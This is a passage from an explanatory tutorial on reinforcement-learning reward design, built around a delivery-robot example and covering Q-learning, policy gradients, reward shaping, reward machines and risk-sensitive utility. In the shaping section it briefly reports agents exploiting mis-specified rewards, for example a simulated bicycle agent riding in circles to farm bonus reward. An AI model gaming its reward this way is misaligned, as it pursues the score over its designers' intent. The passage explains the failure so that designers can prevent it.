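where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the robot already values the road at 4 and the ice at 0, and α = 0.1. It tries the ice and slides back. The bracket is −1 + 4 = 3, so the estimate for the ice rises to 0.3. A delivery on the next crossing raises it to 1.17, and a breakage on the one after that lowers it to about −1.05. Averaged over the three possible results of a crossing, the bracket equals the ice's entry in the value-iteration table, 3 plus 0.3 times the depot's current value. In other words, Q-learning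 is value iteration with samples in place of known probabilities.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) notes that the estimates converge from any starting values if the learning rate shrinks appropriately. The agent must also keep trying every action. A robot that always picked the action with the higher estimate would never have tried the ice, because its estimates started at 4 for the road and 0 for the ice.

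Another method, R-max, addresses this difficulty. As Grześ describes it, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from samples, then solves the Bellman equation for the estimated problem. Until it has sampled an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state of very high value. The robot therefore keeps trying the ice until it has enough data to judge it.

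### The policy gradient

When there are too many states for a table, a designer can describe the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the expected return. That direction is the gradient of J. Since J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), and the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P,

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ)

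The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, so samples can estimate it. The logarithm also turns the product P(τ) into a sum, in which only the π terms depend on θ. The unknown transition probabilities drop out, leaving

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits both the identity and the resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. The derivation assumes that changing θ has no direct effect on the starting state, the transitions or the rewards, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states explicitly. If customers learned the robot's habits and changed when they were at home, the formula would miss part of the effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same derivation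 to language models, whose actions are pieces of text.

For the delivery robot, let the only parameter be q, the chance of choosing the ice whenever it is at the depot. The derivative of log q is 1/q, and the derivative of log(1 − q) is −1/(1 − q). At q = 0.5 these are 2 and −2, so single trips give estimates such as

- road: 4 × (−2) = −8
- ice, delivered at once: 9 × 2 = 18
- ice, broken at once: −21 × 2 = −42

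The true slope is only about 0.28. The Bellman equation gives V = (4 − q)/(1 − 0.3q), which has a slope of 0.2/(1 − 0.3q)². This slope is positive for every q, so with enough samples the robot learns to take the ice every time. In larger problems, following the gradient may end at a policy that is not the best, even though no small change improves it.

Two changes reduce the noise without altering the average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action's term needs only the rewards from that step onwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this simplification but reverses the reason, saying that future rewards don't depend on past actions. Future rewards do depend on past actions, which is why planning is useful. The second change is to subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every return. The ∇log π terms average to zero, so the baseline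 cancels out on average. With a baseline of 4, the three estimates above become 0, 10 and −50.

### Scaling and constant shifts

Designers often adjust rewards to make learning easier, for example to keep the numbers small or to give the agent more frequent feedback. Some of these adjustments also change which policy is best.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, as we saw when we doubled the robot's rewards. It can still affect training, because rewards ten times as large make each policy-gradient step ten times as large unless the designer lowers the learning rate.

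Adding a constant c to every step's reward, by contrast, favours trajectories with more steps. In the original problem with b = 10, adding 2 per step raises the ice's score from 5 to 7 and the road's from 4 to 16. Adding anything above 0.2 per step reverses the choice. Subtracting a constant can also reverse it. With b = 20, the road scores 4 and the ice 3, but subtracting 0.5 per step lowers the road's score to 1 and the ice's to 2.5.

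The shift doesn't change the ranking of policies if every trajectory has the same number of steps. Suppose the owner with b = 10 also gave the 2 points for each step after a trip ended, up to the sixth step. The ice would then score 17 and the road 16, which restores the original order. The ranking also stays the same in a discounted process that never ends, because every policy gains c/(1 − γ). *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting the average reward in continuing problems because this speeds up learning, but warns that the same subtraction may change a problem with episodes. A baseline in the policy gradient avoids this because the designer subtracts it from the whole return, whatever the number of steps.

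An unwanted constant can also enter when the designer fits the reward to data. If people compare pairs of equally long stretches of behaviour, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary choice can decide whether an agent tries to end an episode. One of its solutions is to continue every finished episode in a final state with a reward of 0, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

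*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows the effect in experiments with agents that learn by imitation. These agents get their reward from a classifier trained to tell their behaviour from an expert's, and the designer can choose a formula that makes the reward always positive or always negative. With positive rewards, the agents failed the task in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they were shorter but the agents succeeded less often.

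*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found a similar pattern when training a controller for a search algorithm. Adding between 1 and 5 points to the reward at each step always made the search slower, and on larger problems the controllers failed completely. This is weaker evidence that the shift changed the goal, because shifting rewards also changes how highly the learner rates untried actions. The study shifted rewards for that purpose, and some negative shifts helped.

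### Potential-based shaping

The earlier bonus of 3 for reaching the third point on the road, cancelled when the robot left, is a simple case of shaping with potentials. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that, with a discount γ, it is safe to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition, where the potential Φ gives every state a number. Over a trajectory of N steps, the discounted additions are

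γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})

All the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but Φ(s_N) may differ, so in problems with episodes Φ must be 0 in any state where an episode ends. Every return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Suppose the robot's owner gives the five points on the road potentials of 1 to 5 and every other state 0. Without a discount, each of the first five steps now has a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and the last has 9 − 5 = 4. The road's total reward is still 4, but the robot no longer receives five penalties before its first success.

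Suppose she forgets the terminal condition and sets the potential to 6 for "delivered" and 3 for "broken", because the robot tends to break halfway across. With b = 14, the ice is slightly better than the road under the original rewards, by 4.2 to 4, but after shaping the road is better, by 10 to 9.6. Grześ gives a more extreme case, in which an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent picks the second at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last transition, but this does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. His condition also applies when a time limit ends an episode early. The state where the robot stops then needs a potential of 0 for that trajectory, though it can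 keep its usual potential in others.

Earlier failures showed why cancellation was needed. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting that reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that potentials prevent this because no policy can raise its total by looping, although single steps around a circle may still earn positive shaping rewards.

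As Bahrpeyma notes, only bonuses that are differences of potentials are safe for all possible transition probabilities, but a designer who knows more about her environment may have other safe options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Shaping with potentials thus helps the agent learn without giving it new information about the goal. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding shaping rewards to tabular Q-learning has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ(s) instead of 0, as long as the agent's choices depend only on the differences between its estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same for neural networks.

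The potential can even change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving the potentials it gets from a vision language model. For the terms to cancel, each state's potential must have the same value when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Recomputing only one of these two values for a stored transition breaks the guarantee.

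The terminal condition can slow learning when the only reward is for reaching a goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that all trajectories that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came, so an agent that learns only from whole returns gets no credit for a near miss. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which loses the guarantee but speeds up learning. A designer who does the same should score the finished policies with the original rewards, since the shaped rewards may rank them differently.

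## Recognising tasks that no reward on the given states expresses

A designer may have no utility in mind at all, only a sense of which ways of doing a job are acceptable. Before she scales or shapes any rewards, she needs to know whether some reward would produce the behaviour she wants. Abel and colleagues study this question for a designer who knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount, and has only to supply a Markov reward. They consider deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state, and let a task take three forms:

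- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies share the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.
- An order on policies. A reward expresses it if the policies' values from the starting state fall in that order. The designer may leave some pairs unranked, and the reward can then order those pairs in any way.
- An order on trajectories of a fixed length. Here the returns of the trajectories have to fall in the right order.

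A designer could ask only that the reward make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that such a reward exists for any deterministic policy, such as one that gives 1 for taking the policy's action and 0 for any other. But the designer can write this reward only if she already knows what to do in every state. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour because it leaves the agent little to work out. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too. For example, a robot that drives into a fire and one that never leaves the start both miss the goal, but few designers would call them equally bad.

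### A different choice in each of two states

Suppose the delivery robot visits two neighbouring shops in turn and leaves either tea or coffee at each. The shops share their customers, so the owner wants one to have tea and the other coffee, and doesn't mind which gets which. What the robot leaves at a shop doesn't affect where it goes next.

Write V(tea, coffee) for the value of leaving tea at the first shop and coffee at the second, and similarly for the other three policies. Each value is the sum of one reward from the first shop and one from the second. Therefore

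V(tea, tea) + V(coffee, coffee) = V(tea, coffee) + V(coffee, tea)

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If the two wanted policies both have the highest value V, the right-hand side is 2V. Neither of the unwanted policies can exceed V, so both must equal it, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. If the owner gives 1 point for tea at the first shop and 1 for coffee at the second, for example, one wanted policy scores 2, the other scores 0, and the two unwanted ones score 1.

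The equation still holds if the robot repeats its round forever, with discounting and random delays. Each reward is then weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to its shop, which is the same under all four policies.

Abel and colleagues' example has the same structure. There are two states and two actions, both actions in the first state lead to the second, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose each action in exactly one state. They report that changing the discount or the transition probabilities would not help. To see why, suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. If both reach the second state, then each action is optimal in each state, so all four policies are optimal. If one of them never reaches the second state, its choice there doesn't affect its value, so it ties with an unacceptable policy.

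In the same case, no reward on the given states can express the owner's order on policies or her order on trajectories. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. The owner prefers coffee after tea and tea after coffee, so one of the two multipliers would have to be negative.

### Checking a task by single changes

A proof by Abel and colleagues contains a quick check for larger problems. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in a single state can produce a policy that is at least as good from every state. If a reward expresses the task, we can start from an acceptable policy and improve it one state at a time without reaching an unacceptable one, because the value never falls. For such a task, the acceptable policies must therefore be connected, meaning that we can turn any one of them into any other by changing one state's action at a time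 without leaving the set.

The shops example fails this check because getting from "tea, coffee" to "coffee, tea" takes two changes, and the policy in between leaves the same product at both shops. Another example from Abel and colleagues is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is only the robot's coordinates. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and any two of them differ in every cell.

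A task can pass the check and still have no reward that gives all its acceptable policies the same value and every other policy less. Suppose the owner only wants at least one shop to have tea. The three acceptable policies are connected through "tea, tea", but if all three have the same value, the equation above gives "coffee, coffee" that value too. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for each delivery of tea meets this standard, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. However, rewards of this kind made the robot gamble on delivering both spare parts when the customer needed only one. A reward that meets the weaker standard separates acceptable from unacceptable fixed policies, but the gaps between their values may not match the designer's preferences.

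A task can also be impossible to express with a reward because it specifies what to do in a state the robot never reaches. In a second two-state example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other state. But a robot that takes action 2 at the start never reaches the other state, so no reward can give this policy a higher value than one that differs only there. This task violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption about comparing policies. Most designers can drop such a requirement without losing anything. A designer who cares what the robot would do in the other state can start some of its runs there.

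### Searching for a reward with a linear programme

For a finite problem, a computer can settle whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards,

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The designer knows the transition probabilities, so she can calculate every ρ before choosing any reward. The rewards are then the unknowns in a linear programme, a standard kind of problem in which a computer maximises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. For a set of acceptable policies, the method of Abel and colleagues has five steps:

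1. Calculate ρ for each acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and calculate ρ for these too.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least a margin ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If the largest ε is above 0, the rewards found in step 5 express the task. If it is 0, no reward does. (The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, because doubling them all would otherwise double the margin.)

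For the two shops, let x be the rewards at the first shop and y those at the second. Step 3 requires

x(tea) + y(coffee) = x(coffee) + y(tea)

The fringe consists of the two policies that leave the same product twice. To put them below "tea, coffee", step 4 requires

y(tea) + ε ≤ y(coffee) and x(coffee) + ε ≤ x(tea)

Adding these two inequalities gives x(coffee) + y(tea) + 2ε ≤ x(tea) + y(coffee). The two sums are equal by step 3, so ε cannot be positive, and the method reports that no reward exists.

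Comparing acceptable policies only with the fringe saves a great deal of work. A problem with four states and three actions has 81 policies, but each policy has only 8 neighbours that differ in one state. The other unacceptable policies take care of themselves, because improving any of them step by step until it becomes acceptable leads through the fringe. (The bound in the paper on the size of the fringe leaves out the number of states. The corrected bound is still small enough for the method to be efficient.)

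An order on policies or trajectories needs one constraint for each ranked pair. Trajectories are easier to handle because their returns involve no averaging over chance. In all three cases the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, but the input can be very large. For a problem with ten states and four actions, a complete order would rank more than a million policies.

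The method also works only if rewards can be any numbers. A designer might prefer to use only 0 and 1 because such rewards are easy to read, but Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for an order on policies is then NP-hard. No efficient general method is known for such problems, and probably none exists. Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a decision problem in which a reward of 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false".

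### Random tasks and a grid world

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings and ran the linear programme on them. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies.

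At nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that expressed them. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the weaker standard than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew, and the most striking drop came when the policies within a set became less alike.

The check by single changes explains this drop. Each of the 81 policies has 80 possible partners, and only 8 of them differ from it in a single state. For two different policies drawn at random, the chance that some reward expresses the pair is therefore at most one in ten.

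Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real task would fail. But the experiments show that failures also occur outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues add that the trends are probably specific to the environments they chose.

A second experiment trained an agent on a reward from the linear programme. The environment was a four-by-three grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a wall, a goal and a fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slipped and moved at right angles to its chosen direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chose a safe sideways action and relied on slipping to make progress. The experiment consisted of 50 runs of Q-learning, each with 250 episodes of ten steps.

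With the computed reward, Q-learning soon found one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended close to them but did not reach either, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The comparison measures success by closeness to the two cautious policies, so it favours the reward computed from them. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is necessarily better and that the two convey different objectives. The usual reward is still the wrong one for a designer who wants that much caution, however long the training lasts.

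### Tasks about what remains possible

A designer may want one reward for several environments. If they share the same states and actions, she can put the constraints from all of them into a single linear programme. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward suits them all. In an example by Abel and colleagues, the robot should take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the robot where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are reversed. The correct actions therefore lead the robot to stay in the first state in one environment and in the second state in the other, so no reward on states alone fits both. A reward that can also depend on the action resolves this conflict, because giving a point for each correct action works in both environments.

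Other conflicts remain. Suppose the robot's owner tells it that it must always be able to return to the depot, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a philosophers' term for facts about what could or must happen. They define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function. One of their examples gives 1 point for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

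If the owner knows the site, she can translate her instruction into an ordinary reward. For example, if the courtyard gate locks behind anyone who goes in, she can subtract points for entering the courtyard. At a second site, where the gate opens from both sides, the same reward would penalise a harmless short cut. It would also not penalise the robot for entering a one-way lane that the first site didn't have.

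Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for modal tasks in general. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. The designer can find it by evaluating the modal reward with the known transition function. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the transition function makes no real difference to the task.

Giving the robot a memory wouldn't solve this. If it enters the courtyard and stays there until its battery runs out, its history is the same whether or not the gate has locked. It has disobeyed only if the gate has locked, but a reward based on its history would be the same in both cases.

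Skalse and Abate argue that it is not enough for a reward to exist for each known environment, because someone has to list all the states from which return is impossible. This takes detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is meant to do without. Their objection is weaker for a warehouse with a reliable map, where a short program can produce the list by searching backwards from the depot, and much stronger when the surroundings are unknown or keep changing. Algorithms exist for some modal tasks, including several for avoiding side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent causes on its way to a goal. Skalse and Abate also outline an approach for a wider class of modal tasks.

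Modal instructions can be worth this trouble. If ice is less slippery in the simulator than in reality, a robot trained only to avoid accidents will drive too close to danger. The error matters less if the robot has learned to avoid places from which an accident could quickly follow.

### Adding a record to the state

The shop task is easier to fix. If the state at the second shop includes what the robot left at the first, the owner can give 1 point for leaving the other product. Adding such information to the state is called state augmentation. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves their two-state example. For the instruction to keep moving in the same direction, the state only has to include the direction in which the robot first moved.

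For the spare-part designer, as we saw, the state only has to record whether a parcel has arrived. With the loss of 1 point for a breakdown included, her rewards are:

| Record | Event | New record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing delivered | delivery | part delivered | 1 |
| part delivered | delivery | part delivered | 0 |
| either | breakdown | unchanged | −1 |

One delivery and two deliveries now both have a return of 1, and a delivery followed by a breakdown has a return of 0, as she wanted. The robot now chooses the certain delivery, worth 1, over the earlier 60% gamble on delivering both parcels, worth 0.6. When the robot is at the depot with a parcel, it can either cross the ice, which holds with probability 0.8, or stay where it is. If nothing has arrived yet, crossing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot crosses. If the customer already has a part, crossing is worth −0.2,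 so it stays. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so a policy based on position alone could not make both choices.

The table is a small reward machine, a device that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, here the two values of the record. A labelling function L turns each transition (s, a, s′) of the environment into an event e. As *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, one function, δᵤ(u, e), then gives the machine's next state, another, δᵣ(u, e), gives the reward, and the agent's policy depends on the pair (s, u). The Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

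V*(s, u) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [δᵣ(u, e) + γV*(s′, δᵤ(u, e))]

where e = L(s, a, s′). Everything that worked for ordinary states works for these pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as providing just enough memory to turn the reward back into an ordinary Markov one, so that standard learning algorithms apply.

Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, use a similar device for programs with random steps. They add "ghost variables", which record information for the reward without affecting what the program does. One of their constructions gives a reward only on the first visit to a chosen kind of state and uses a variable to record that visit. This is the spare-part reward in another notation. However, their programs make no decisions, while a robot must be able to read its record and act on it. Schröer and Katoen warn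 that the extra information creates complications once a program includes decisions.

### What the record costs

If the environment has |S| states and the record has |U| values, there can be up to |S| × |U| pairs. A robot with eight states and the spare-part record has at most 16. The size of the record depends on the task and not directly on the number of parcels. "At least one of ten" still needs only two values, but a task that depends on exactly which of ten parcels have arrived needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes up to 8,192 pairs. Some pairs never occur, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines policies only on those that the agent can reach. If the record is a count without an upper limit, the number of pairs can be infinite. In Schröer and Katoen's example, a process with a single state and one point per step has infinitely many states once the total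 is recorded.

With more pairs, the agent usually needs more experience to try every action in each one. Learning also depends on when the rewards arrive. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks in which the reward guides the steps that advance the memory from tasks in which it does not. The spare-part task belongs to the first group because the delivery that changes the record also earns the point. The shoe task belongs to the second because delivering the left shoe changes the record but earns nothing. The robot may therefore have to deliver both shoes by chance before it receives any sign that the first delivery was useful.

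The designer must also know which past events matter, and the robot must be able to detect them. Suppose only the owner can see the record, and she sends the robot the correct rewards. If the customer already has a part on half of the robot's visits to the depot, crossing the ice is worth 0.2 on average, and the robot always crosses because it can't tell when a second delivery is useless. With the same rewards and access to the record, it would stay put when a part had already arrived and would score 0.3 on average.

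Several researchers try to obtain the machine without writing it by hand. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from ordinary-language task descriptions, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* infers them from recorded behaviour. Such a machine can still leave out a distinction the designer cares about, so she should test it on trajectories such as a delivery followed by a breakdown.

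Ordinary reward machines attach a fixed number to each event, so they cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* replaces these numbers with probability distributions. A designer who writes her own machine can instead use the average of each noisy reward, which leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The limitation matters more to someone who has to reconstruct a machine from the rewards it produced.

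### Comparing ways to state an objective

A designer could also state her objective in a form other than rewards on single transitions. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 such forms. They count one form as able to express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

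Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but they cannot express every task. One example is the instruction never to enter the courtyard, where a single visit counts as complete failure. One can write this directly in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and score a policy by the probability that the statement comes true. A robot that enters with a fixed probability each day, however small, will eventually enter, so it scores 0, while a robot that never enters scores 1. No reward machine with a discount below 1 can reproduce this ranking, because its scores change only slightly when the policy changes slightly.

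Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. A statement is either true or false of a trajectory, so if the policies and environment are deterministic, every policy scores 0 or 1. At least two of any three routes must then tie, so the owner cannot rank a fast delivery above a medium one and a medium one above a slow one. The long-run average reward can produce both sharp jumps and fine gradations, but it ignores one-off losses.

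Subramani and colleagues compare these three forms with two others and find that each of the five can express a task that the other four cannot. One of those two adds a term that depends on how the policy randomises its actions, and the other applies a function to the expected return. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward also often cannot express risk-averse objectives or objectives that combine several rewards.

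More expressive forms of objective exist, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general. The most expressive form is a direct ranking of all policies, which covers every task by definition but requires the designer to produce the whole ranking herself. Another powerful form combines several rewards, and it needs 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 of them to reach its full expressive power in a problem with eight states and two actions.

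The comparison doesn't measure how hard each form is to use, and it covers only policies that choose actions from the environment's current state. This excludes the spare-part robot, which crosses the ice before the first delivery and stays at the depot afterwards. A designer who can give her robot a record of past events has more options than the comparison suggests, and if what she wants depends on those events, a small reward machine is probably the first thing to try.

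## Deciding whether the average is the right measure

If the state includes a record of past deliveries, the spare-part designer can write rewards that match her utilities. But the robot still ranks its policies by their average return, which doesn't reflect how widely the returns vary. Skalse and Abate consider someone who would rather have a sure 5 points than an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will always choose it. Whether that choice is a mistake depends on what the points measure.

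### Expected utility and expected return

Someone who maximises expected utility can still dislike risk. Skalse and Abate note that most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. A utility equal to the square root of the money gives the same preference, with an expected utility of about 949 for the sure amount and 707 for the gamble. The square root is concave, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow such a utility because they don't restrict how the utility of an outcome depends on the money in it.

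An expected-reward objective uses the return itself as the utility. An extra point adds the same utility whether a robot has earned none or a thousand, so the robot is risk-neutral in the return. It values any gamble on points the same as getting the gamble's average for certain.

This does no harm if the points are already the owner's utilities. Suppose she chose b = 20 by answering that the ice would have to hold with probability 0.833. The 20 already includes her dislike of risk. If a colleague then applies a concave function to the returns to make the robot "more careful", he counts her dislike of risk twice. Under an exponential utility with α = 0.1, explained below, the robot would take the ice only if it held with probability at least 0.966.

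The average can be the wrong measure when the points come from an account book or a game's scoring system rather than from the owner's preferences. It can also be wrong when the owner has answered questions about one trip and the objective adds up hundreds of them. If she can afford to replace one robot a year but would have to close after losing three, three breakages are far more than three times as bad as one. She may still satisfy the independence axiom and the other basic conditions, but her utilities do not add up across trips.

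### Why a new reward cannot bend the return

Economists model risk aversion by applying a concave function f to the payoff. A designer might hope to do the same by finding a second reward whose return equals f of the first one. Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 2 that for γ of at least 0.5 this works only if f is a change of scale. If two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, then

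G₁ = b·G₂ + a

for some a and some positive b, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns.

A small case shows why. Suppose a step can earn 0, 0.75 or 1 point, and γ = 0.5. Earning 0.75 at every step gives a return of 1.5. Earning 1 at each of the first two steps and nothing afterwards also gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A second reward, r₂, that ranks trajectories in the same way must preserve this tie, so

2 r₂(0.75) = 1.5 r₂(1) + 0.5 r₂(0)

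and r₂(0.75) lies exactly three quarters of the way from r₂(0) to r₂(1). Replacing each reward by its square root breaks the tie, because √0.75 is about 0.87. The same argument fixes every other reward between the lowest and the highest. If γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of highest and lowest rewards matches the return from any constant reward in between.

It follows that no Markov reward can turn the return into its exponential, its logarithm, its square root or a quadratic function of it, which covers the standard utilities for risk aversion. (Skalse and Abate print the exponential utility without its minus sign, so that it falls as the payoff rises, but their result holds for either sign.)

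The theorem needs some condition on γ, though the paper leaves this question open. At γ = 0.1, all the steps after a given step together carry only 0.11 times the weight of that step, so the first step at which two reward sequences differ determines which is better. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then rank all trajectories exactly as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 do, although neither set is a rescaling of the other. Designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more, so this exception matters little in practice.

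A second, more important exception applies when only possible trajectories count and the problem is a tree, meaning that a single path leads to each state. The new return can then be any function of the old one, whereas the theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur. The same is true of the first delivery problem, because its three trajectories share no transitions. Skalse and Abate object, as they do for modal tasks, that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. But in a tree, the state determines all the reward the robot has earned so far, and in other problems a designer can add that information to the state.

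### Exponential utility

One concave utility needs no such record if there is no discount. Let

u(G) = 1 − exp(−αG)

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. If the first reward is r and the later ones add up to G′, then

u(r + G′) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr) u(G′)

This is the form r′ + m·u of an affine-reward process, with r′ = 1 − exp(−αr) and m = exp(−αr). The multiplier m is always positive, so the preferences are memoryless, but they are not additive because m equals 1 only when r = 0. Theorem 2 assumes a constant discount, so it does not exclude this form, in which m varies with the reward.

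To compare a gamble with a sure return, we can calculate its certainty equivalent, the sure return that has the same utility:

CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αG)]

With b = 10, the ice has a return of 9 with probability 0.8 and −11 with probability 0.2. Its average is 5, so a risk-neutral robot prefers it to the road's sure 4. At α = 0.1, the expectation in the formula is

0.8 × exp(−0.9) + 0.2 × exp(1.1) ≈ 0.926

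so the certainty equivalent is about 0.77 and the road wins easily. Other values of α give:

| α | Certainty equivalent of the ice | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 5 | ice |
| 0.01 | 4.67 | ice |
| 0.05 | 3.09 | road |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | road |
| 1 | −9.39 | road |
| no limit | −11 | road |

The two routes tie when α is about 0.028. The ends of the table match *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), which describes the plain average and the worst case as the two limits of this measure. A negative α makes the robot seek risk, which can suit a task where only the best of several attempts counts.

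*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces this objective to a 1972 paper by Howard and James Matheson. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call it the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive dynamic decision-making, mainly because it is easy to work with. For small α, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average minus α/2 times the variance. The ice has a variance of 64, so at α = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.8 instead of 0.77, which overvalues a gamble with a rare, severe loss.

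Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also connect such measures to distrust of the stated probabilities. At α = 0.1, the robot weighs the two returns as if the ice broke 65% of the time instead of 20%, though the formula adds back an amount for the gap between those probabilities. An owner who suspects the ice is more likely to break than she estimated may therefore want the same cautious choices as one who dreads breakages. The first owner would usually do better to measure the ice, since α makes the robot cautious about every risk it takes.

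With an exponential utility, rewards already collected don't affect the robot's later choices, as in other affine-reward processes. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that a Bellman equation therefore still holds, value iteration works, and some fixed policy is best from every state onwards. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a 2007 proof by Müller that only linear utility, which gives the plain average, and exponential utility have certainty equivalents that are monetary risk measures. Such a measure must change by exactly c when every return rises by c. This requires u(c + x) and u(x) to rank all gambles the same way, so they can differ only in zero point and unit. Only linear and exponential functions meet this condition for every c.

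Doubling all rewards doesn't change which behavior maximizes expected reward, but here it has the same effect as doubling α, so an engineer who doubles the rewards must halve α to compensate. Discounting causes a bigger problem. It multiplies the payoffs of a gamble at step t by γ^t, so the robot's risk aversion toward that gamble is αγ^t. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a robot offered a choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0 takes the 5 if the offer comes at step 10 or earlier, but takes the gamble if the same offer comes later.

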